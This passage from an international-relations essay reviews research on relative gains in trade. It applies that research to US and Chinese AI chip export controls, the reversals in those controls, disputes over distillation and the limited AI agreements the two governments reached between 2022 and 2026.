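Joanne Gowa and Edward Mansfield made a similar comparison on a larger scale in *Power Politics and International Trade* (1993). They argued that trade has a "security externality", meaning an effect on national security that traders ignore. The gains from trade can pay for armed forces, so trading with an ally makes a state safer and trading with an enemy makes it less safe. They therefore expected allies to trade more freely with each other, especially in a world of two blocs, where an ally is less likely to change sides.

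One study examined trade between major powers over the eighty years from 1905, allowing for the size of their economies and the distance between them. Alliances had a large and statistically significant effect on trade, and the effect was stronger when there were two dominant powers than when there were several.

Other causes could produce the same result. Countries with similar governments may both trade more with each other and form alliances more readily. The period with two dominant powers was also the Cold War, when communist planning limited trade between the blocs regardless of what governments thought about relative gains. *Alliances, Imperfect Markets, and Major-Power Trade* (Gowa and Mansfield, 2004) later extended the pair's work to goods with increasing returns to scale, which get cheaper to make as output grows. Firms that make such goods invest heavily before they sell anything,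 so they may prefer allied markets because those are less likely to close. Allies could then trade more with each other even if no government was trying to hold its enemies back.

Later studies of alliances and trade also disagreed. Long (2003), in *Defense Pacts and International Trade*, argues that this is because alliances differ in what they promise. A state has more reason to welcome a partner's growing strength if the partner has promised to defend it than if the two have only agreed not to attack each other.

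Liberman studied rivals that kept trading before they went to war. Britain kept its market open to German goods before 1914, even as the two countries built battleships against each other. The United States supplied most of Japan's oil until 1941. Liberman concluded that relative economic gains matter little when there are several major powers. The cases are striking because the security threat was real. But both pairs of rivals ended up fighting, so the cases show only that governments may tolerate a rival's gains, not that it is safe to do so.

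Some countries even trade with each other during a war. In *Sleeping with the Enemy* (1999), Barbieri and Levy compared trade trends for seven pairs of states since 1870 before, during and after their wars. In most cases, war had no significant effect on trade, although trade sometimes dropped temporarily. Seven pairs are a small sample, however. In 2001, Charles Anderton and John Carter applied a similar method to more pairs and found that wars between major powers usually did disrupt trade.

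In *Wartime Commercial Policy and Trade between Enemies* (2021), Grinberg argues that governments ban some wartime trade with the enemy and allow the rest because some gains from trade take much longer than others to become military power, though all of them eventually can. A government can safely sell its enemy a product that will help only after the war is over. It should ban more products if it expects a long war, because the enemy will have more time to use them, or if its own survival is in danger.

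In *Trade in War*, Grinberg argues that states also weigh the revenue they would lose from a ban. A state bans a product if the enemy can use the gains quickly and the ban would lose the state little revenue. But it may keep selling a militarily useful product if the income matters to its long-term security. The theory therefore explains trade between enemies without assuming that they have stopped caring about relative gains.

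Some evidence also supports the realist worry about depending on a rival's goods. In *International Power*, Liu and Yang (2025) found that countries whose relations worsen adjust their trade to make their threats to cut it off more credible in future disputes, a motive that a study of armies and alliances would miss.

### Whether citizens mind a partner's larger gain

Survey experiments avoid part of the inference problem because a researcher can describe the same gain for the respondent's country to two randomly assigned groups and vary only what the foreign partner gets.

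In one of the earlier experiments, David Rousseau asked American students and members of the public in Virginia about a trade agreement that would bring small gains to the United States and major gains to another country. They were more willing to support it if that country was Russia or Canada than if it was China or Japan. Russia had far more nuclear weapons than China, and Japan had none, so the respondents were probably thinking more about economic competition than about military danger. In *Motivations for Choice*, Rousseau (2002) found that concern for relative gains varied with people's beliefs, the opponent and the situation. Some people focused on relative gains when both sides stood to gain, but on absolute gains when they faced losses.

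*The Impact of In-group Favoritism on Trade Preferences* (Mutz and Kim, 2017) reports an experiment that varied the partner country's gain, using a representative sample of 2,350 Americans. In the main comparison, all respondents read about a policy that would create American jobs. Some read that it would also create jobs in the partner country, and others read that it would destroy jobs there. Average support was almost the same in both groups, at 2.78 and 2.74 on a four-point scale.

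Preferences differed from that average according to how much people valued social hierarchy. Those who valued it more than most preferred the policy that hurt the partner, and those who valued it less preferred the one that helped both countries. Half of the sample had said months earlier that trade helped other countries' employment and hurt America's, and people with this view also preferred the partner to lose. But respondents thought the United States would gain more if the partner lost jobs, even though they were told its gain would be the same either way. Some who seemed to want a relative gain may therefore have expected a larger absolute one.

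Yeung and Quek (2022), in *Relative Gains in the Shadow of a Trade War*, also pointed out that destroying foreign jobs improves America's relative position but harms people, and that the effects of these two considerations on average support could cancel out. Their experiment, with 1,733 Americans in August 2018, therefore included a policy that would benefit both countries. Some respondents also read that the partner would gain significantly more than the United States. The table shows how much such extra information changed support for each policy, on a scale from 0 to 6.

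| Policy | Extra information | Change if the partner was China | Change if the partner was an unnamed country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove import limits, so both countries gain | The partner gains more | −0.71 | −0.29 |
| Impose import limits, so the United States gains and the partner loses | The partner loses more than the United States gains | −0.57 | −0.80 |

The first row supports the realist view, though the result for the unnamed country was only marginally significant. The second row contradicts Grieco's formula, in which a bigger loss for the partner always makes a policy more attractive, but it fits his comment that states mind a gap against them more than they value one in their favour. Many respondents said they did not want to hurt foreigners, and there was little evidence that fear of retaliation was the cause.

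Respondents in the experiment were not told how much either country would gain, so some may have taken China's larger gain as a sign that American negotiators had made a bad deal. The gains also went to citizens rather than to armed forces. The result is evidence that people compare gains, but not that they do so because they fear an attack.

*Power Transitions and International Economic Cooperation* (Nguyen, Sattler and Schweinberger, 2022) tested whether a forecast of national decline has a similar effect. It surveyed 1,900 Americans and 2,494 Chinese people. Some saw a graph in which another country's economy would overtake their own by 2030. All of them then judged a proposed trade agreement with that country. On a scale from −2 to 2, average American support was 0.7 among people who saw no forecast, 0.4 among those who saw an unnamed country overtaking the United States, and 0.1 among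 those who saw China overtaking it.

Nguyen and colleagues describe these as falls of 43% and 86%, which makes them sound larger than they are. If the same answers were scored from 1 to 5, support would fall from 3.7 to 3.4 and 3.1, or by about 8% and 16%. Support still clearly fell, and Chinese respondents also became less supportive when they read that their country would decline relative to an unnamed partner.

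However, Chinese support fell most when the forecast showed China overtaking the United States, which fear of decline cannot explain. Distrust of the United States is a more likely cause, and distrust of China may explain some of the American reaction. The forecasts also included no claim that the trade agreement would cause the change in power.

Fear of cheating could contribute to that distrust. American politicians have often accused China of breaking its trade promises. In experiments with 4,181 people in the United States and China, Schweinberger (2022) found that such accusations affected attitudes toward trade cooperation. An American who opposes a deal with China may therefore worry about unequal gains, broken promises or both.

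Even a perfect survey experiment would measure citizens' opinions rather than governments' decisions. Voters can push a government to reject a visible trade deal, but most will never hear about a small change in the licensing of satellite parts. Officials also have intelligence about a rival's armed forces that survey respondents lack, and they face consequences if they are wrong.

### From small, slow gains to AI

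Ordinary trade deals change the balance of power very little. The US International Trade Commission estimated in 2019 that the agreement replacing NAFTA, the North American trade pact, would raise American output by 0.35%. Suppose A and B both start at 100 and a deal adds 0.5 to A and 1 to B, the same two-to-one split as in the 50/100 deal. If the odds of victory are calculated as in the earlier example, B's chance of winning a war rises from 50% to only 50.2%, compared with 64% after the 50/100 deal.

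Morrow's conclusion that a state can trade with a rival and pay for its defence out of the gains is therefore very plausible for deals of this size. But it depends on A being able to rearm in time, and the next table shows how quickly timing could become a problem if AI raised growth rates. For two economies that start equal, it gives the number of years until B's is a third larger than A's, as it would be after the 50/100 deal.

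| A's annual growth | B's annual growth | Years until B is a third larger |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 4% | 30 |
| 10% | 15% | 6.5 |
| 20% | 30% | 3.6 |
| 50% | 100% | 1 |

A new fighter or submarine can take more than ten years to develop. If A's economy grew at 3% a year and B's at 4%, A would have time to notice the trend and build several generations of weapons. If they grew at 50% and 100%, B's economy would be a third larger than A's before A had finished designing the first one. AI might shorten A's development times too, but A would then depend on having AI nearly as good as B's.

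Grinberg's point about how long gains take to become military power is probably the most useful finding for AI, because one can apply it to each product separately. A rival could use a model that finds flaws in computer systems as soon as it received one, but might need years to get any military benefit from cheaper office software. The theory predicts that governments will restrict the model much more than the office software, unless they badly need the revenue. If a lead of a few months could be decisive, revenue in later years would be a weaker reason to keep selling.

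The evidence on alliances should apply fairly well to advanced AI. A government has more reason to share AI with a country that has promised to defend it, and AI has the increasing returns that Gowa and Mansfield studied, since training a model costs far more than copying it. Liberman's cases are a weaker guide because they came from a world with several major powers, whereas two countries lead in AI. The goods that Britain and Germany sold each other also did not threaten to change the balance of power within a year or two.

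Surveys on AI suggest that Americans want to be ahead, but they don't measure what people would give up for it. In a poll of 3,488 American adults by the Pew Research Center (2026), only 22% thought it was not too or not at all important for the United States to lead the world in AI. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* also found strong support for keeping an advantage over China. It noted, however, that the chatbot from the Chinese company DeepSeek became the most downloaded app on Apple's and Google's stores after its release in January 2025. People who want their country to lead may still choose a rival's product if it is useful.

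An experiment in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* (2019) tested whether short messages could change Americans' views of an AI arms race with China. Most had little effect, but one reduced agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI by 27%. This suggests that public support for racing is not completely fixed. The experiment did not test relative gains directly, which would require comparing AI agreements that give the United States the same benefit but China different benefits.

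Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) studied preventive war in a laboratory game in which one side was about to become stronger and the other could fight first. High fighting costs almost eliminated preventive wars, provided that the rising side made a large enough offer at the start. The players risked only money, but the need for an early offer is relevant to AI. A state whose growth was about to accelerate would need to offer its rival a good deal before the balance changed, and at the fastest growth rates in the table it would have less than a year to negotiate one.

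## What US and Chinese AI policy since 2022 shows

Since 2022, the American and Chinese governments have made choices about AI with far more at stake than the players had in that laboratory game. The four views predict different choices.

| View | Expected policy on technology | Expected agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Neorealist | The leader gives up sales to slow its rival, and the rival pays extra to avoid depending on the leader | Few, and only where neither side gains on the other |
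| Neoliberal | Each side eases restrictions in return for concessions | Written rules with monitoring |
| Abundance | Restrictions ease as the expected gains from AI grow | Early bargains over how to share those gains |
| Conditional | Restrictions fall on goods with few suppliers and quick military uses, while other trade continues | Many on harmless subjects, few on dangerous ones |

### The largest possible lead

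The United States openly changed its policy in September 2022. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022) that the country had previously tried to stay only "a couple of generations ahead" of its competitors in certain key technologies. For advanced chips, he said, it must now "maintain as large of a lead as possible".

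Under the old aim of keeping a lead of fixed size, American firms could safely sell China any chip that was old enough. The new aim is the largest lead possible, so any sale does some harm, because every chip that adds to China's computing power reduces the lead. The old aim resembles that of Grieco's defensive positionalist, and the new one is closer to that of Mearsheimer's offensive state. But Sullivan applied the new aim only to a few "foundational" technologies, not to trade in general.

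Three weeks later, new controls restricted China's ability to buy advanced chips and to make its own, according to *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) from the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs American export controls. A Chinese-owned factory that made logic chips at 16 nanometres or below could expect the bureau to refuse licences for equipment. The bureau said China used advanced chips to develop weapons, speed up military decisions and commit human rights abuses. Officials repeated Sullivan's phrase about the lead at a briefing the following week, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *US Government Expands Export Controls* (2022).

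The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* objects that the companies developing China's most advanced models are civilian, with little or no connection to the armed forces. This weakens the claim that a particular chip would end up in a weapons programme. It weakens the neorealist argument less, because that argument requires only that China could put its computing power to military use later. The essay also says that Japan and the Netherlands were brought into the controls against their will. Both countries make equipment for chip factories, and the United States could not have kept that equipment from China without their cooperation.

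### What American firms gave up

*A Costly Illusion of Control* puts the cost to chip companies, including Asian and European ones, at hundreds of billions of dollars. According to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), the investment bank Jefferies forecast that one rule issued in November 2026 would cost Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, between $44 billion and $62 billion of data-centre revenue in the next year. But the article also reports that Nvidia's acting chief executive, Colette Kress, expected demand for newer chips to keep overall revenue from suffering.

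Kress's point matters for judging how much the United States sacrificed. Suppose a chip costs $6,000 to make and a Chinese company would pay $30,000 for it. If nobody else wants the chip, refusing the sale costs $24,000 in profit, but if another customer would pay $27,000, refusing costs only $3,000. Suppose also that the chip would add the equivalent of $30,000 to China's capability. The United States should then refuse the sale if its positional weight, ψ, is above 0.8 when there is no other buyer, but above only 0.1 when there is one. When chips are scarce, even a government that cares little about its relative position might therefore block sales to a rival. Lost sales to China thus overstate how much the United States has paid to stay ahead.

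Chip companies pay for research out of their revenue, though, so controls that reduce that revenue could eventually shrink the American lead.

### Four years of reversals

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and restricted exports of some models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, the rule was meant to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while giving access to countries and companies that accepted security conditions. American firms would have lost some sales in third countries, and China would have had fewer ways to obtain chips through those countries.

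Chip companies and friendly governments protested. In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule, and it formally withdrew most of the rule in November 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. But the administration still cared about China's gains. A month before the 2025 announcement, it had banned exports of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to sell in China under the earlier controls.

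The Trump administration's AI Action Plan followed in the summer, with the subtitle "Winning the Race". Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, contrasts this with the Biden administration's view of AI as a race that the United States could lead but not necessarily win. Werbach argues that the Trump administration, despite wanting to win outright, became more willing to let Chinese companies use American technology because it wanted the whole world to run American models on American chips. A sale then brings in revenue, takes a customer from a Chinese chipmaker and gives Washington something it can later withhold. So one can also defend selling on grounds of relative gains.

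The plan promised "a new golden age of human flourishing" as the reward for winning. This is a problem for the abundance view, because the plan expected enormous gains from AI and still aimed for the United States to come first. Drexler could fairly reply that the plan did not consider a thousandfold expansion, or what a failed attempt to win might destroy.

After meeting the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in 2025, Trump said he would allow sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a more powerful chip than the H20. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. It required that sales not delay American orders, that an American laboratory test the chips first, and that shipments of each product to China not exceed half of those to American customers. The government also collected a 25% tariff as the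 chips passed through the United States. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained off limits, so the policy looked much like the one Sullivan had abandoned.

The 50% cap limited China's relative gain but did not prevent it. Suppose American customers have 100 H200s and China has none. If China buys 50, the American share of the two countries' H200s falls from 100% to 67%. The United States gains only money from the deal, because American customers would have had their 100 anyway.

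Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, then stopped shipping them. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) notes that Kress did not explain why. The day before Kress announced the halt, the United States issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting abroad the computing power they could not buy at home. Anyone supplying advanced American chips to a foreign data centre now needs a licence if the data centre provides Chinese companies with more computing power than about 570 of the most powerful chips that the January rule covered.

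The table shows how each American decision affected the country's own income and its position relative to China.

| Decision | Effect on American income | Effect on China | What the United States gave up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip controls, October 2022 | Fewer sales | Less computing power | Absolute gains |
| Diffusion rule, January 2025 | Fewer sales in third countries, if enforced | Fewer indirect supplies | Absolute gains |
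| H20 ban, April 2025 | Fewer sales | Less computing power | Absolute gains |
| Dropping the diffusion rule, May 2025 | More sales | More indirect supplies | Relative gains |
| H200 permission, January 2026 | More sales and tariff revenue | More computing power, but more dependence | Relative gains, at least at first |
| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | Fewer sales in third countries | Less rented computing power | Absolute gains |

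### The dispute over distillation

China can also gain on the United States by training its models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation. In September 2026, the US government accused Chinese AI companies of doing this. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing models.

Chinese models may also have stayed close to American ones for reasons other than distillation. Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, point to China's skilled engineers and DeepSeek's efficient use of a limited number of chips. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips, possibly in data centres outside China.

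The accusation of distillation combines the fear of cheating with the fear of unequal gains. Distillation leaves the American model intact, so the American company loses mainly future sales, while the United States may lose much of its lead. An institution could monitor a rule against distillation only if both governments first agreed that it was cheating, which may be difficult because the technique is so common. The accuser also gives up very little by making an accusation. American companies would lose revenue if they stopped selling access to their best models, so that would be stronger evidence of concern for relative position.

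### Whether China is racing

Chinese leaders usually describe relations with the United States in terms of absolute gains. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official account of a meeting in Shenzhen on November 19, Xi asked both sides to "work toward mutual benefit" in trade. This may be sincere, but we would also expect it from a country that is behind in technology, which gains more than the leader when technology flows freely.

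China's plans clearly show that it cares about its rank in AI. The Brookings Institution's *US-China relations in the age of artificial intelligence* describes a 2017 plan to catch up in AI by 2020 and become a global leader by 2030. Xi has since told the country to "take the lead and win advantages" in AI. Werbach nonetheless thinks that China sees AI as a means to other ends, partly because its developers are less focused on building a system that matches human intelligence in general. Sullivan later wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that American policy had rested for decades on the assumption that China was running "the same race", a few steps behind. If China mainly wants to use AI in its factories, each country could lead in what it values most, but the United States would still have reason to worry because those factories could also make drones.

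In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that the idea of a race is misleading. Research and supply chains cross borders, so one country's progress often helps the other. Talk of a race also encourages speed over safety and makes each side see the other's precautions as hostile. Xiao adds that a government might mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack and have little time to check. These are good reasons for the two governments to talk, but they don't show that either has stopped trying to get ahead.

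Beijing restricted imports of H200 chips even though Chinese companies needed the computing power and the United States had agreed to sell them the chips. AsiaOne, citing Reuters, reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026, and that several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Technopolis News that Beijing preferred to build demand for China's own chips.

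China might do this for purely economic reasons, but the benefits could be slow to arrive. Suppose imported chips would be worth 10 a year to Chinese companies, while Chinese chips would be worth 6 a year for the first four years and 12 a year afterwards, once the extra orders have helped Chinese manufacturers improve. China would lose 16 in the first four years and need eight more to make up the loss. Few governments would wait twelve years just to break even. The policy makes much more sense if China expects the United States to cut off supplies, as it had done with the H20. China also had reason to be wary of buying if, as American officials said, sales would give the United States leverage.

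### What the two governments agreed

Trump and Xi discussed AI at the White House in September 2026. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that they would create a channel for AI safety. Mills (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, reports only that they agreed to continue a dialogue on AI and to discuss how to notify each other about incidents. Mills also quotes the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, as saying there were "no specific new AI developments". Both accounts suggest that the governments still had to work out how such a channel would operate.

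In Shenzhen two months later, Trump said the leaders had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026) reported an agreement on "minimum guardrails". On the same day, Trump opposed worldwide rules for AI (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The leaders left their disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

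The most specific commitment came from the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who said that Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). But Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, 2026). Udinmwen noted that neither government had explained how the agreement would work (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

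In late 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that people must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The two governments announced this in separate written accounts of their meeting, not in a signed agreement as Werbach says.

Either commitment would be difficult to verify. An inspector who examines a weapon cannot tell whether an officer will consider each target or just press a button. This makes human involvement hard to check, like a ship's oil discharges at sea, whereas inspectors can examine the ship's tanks in port.

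Brundage and Werner suggest that the US and China have cooperated to a limited extent because their interests coincide at the extremes of what AI might bring but diverge in between. Both countries want to survive and to enjoy AI's benefits, but their interests differ over relative gains and the distribution of power.

The part about danger fits Grieco's rule, under which even a very anxious state accepts a deal that benefits both sides equally. An incident channel is easy to agree on because neither state gives up any capability by using it, so such an agreement is little evidence of how much either state minds the other's gains. Werbach points out that this common ground is limited, because many of the most dangerous uses of AI, such as finding unknown flaws in software, also have military or intelligence value, and neither country is likely to give them up.

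The part about benefits seems right for a cure for cancer, but wrong for very rapid growth that leaves one economy much larger than the other. Brundage and Werner recognise that a single event can affect both general welfare and national advantage. Trump called the release of DeepSeek's R1 model a "wake-up call" for American companies, but also said Americans would benefit from the model's greater efficiency.

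Brundage and Werner also warn against pursuing a lead too aggressively, because Chinese leaders might neglect safety or speed up plans to invade Taiwan if they came to see American AI as a threat to Communist Party rule. Brundage and Werner expect China to obtain very powerful AI eventually whatever the United States does, and think export controls can only delay this. A country that shares this view has less to gain from a larger lead and more reason to make agreements before the lead shrinks.

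### Lobbying and bargaining

The motives for the American decisions are as hard to infer as those in the older trade disputes, and concern for relative position is not the only possible explanation. Nvidia's lobbying probably helped win permission for the H200 sales, which followed months of effort by its chief executive, Jensen Huang. But lobbying by chip companies cannot explain the 2022 controls or the remote-access rule, both of which lost those companies customers.

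Trade bargaining explains some of the timing. Trump first agreed to H200 sales after a summit with Xi, in a year when China had restricted exports of rare earths, metals that many manufacturers need. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Trump suggested Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed restrictions on a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips to China, to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. Neoliberals describe this kind of linkage between issues, although here it may have weakened enforcement. But the remote-access rule took effect on November 19, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, timing that a government trying to please China would probably have avoided.

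Disagreements within the government may account for some of the rest. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, though the bureau is part of the Commerce Department. A few days earlier, Bessent had publicly criticised Commerce for acting too late. The models give each state a single positional weight, but American policy may depend on which department prevails.

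None of these explanations accounts for the ban on selling China the most advanced chips. The Biden and Trump administrations both kept it, even though they disagreed about tariffs, allies and AI regulation, and even though Nvidia, one of the world's most valuable companies, lobbied against it for years. The most likely reason is that both administrations feared what China could do with the chips.

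Yet in Shenzhen the same American government discussed about $60 billion of tariff reductions and larger Chinese purchases of American farm products. This fits the conditional view, in which a state worries more about a rival's gains the more easily the rival can turn them into military power. That view explains well why the United States keeps treating chips differently from soybeans. It explains less well why the United States allowed H200 sales in January and tightened its controls in November. Lobbying, bargaining and rivalries between departments probably mattered more in those decisions.
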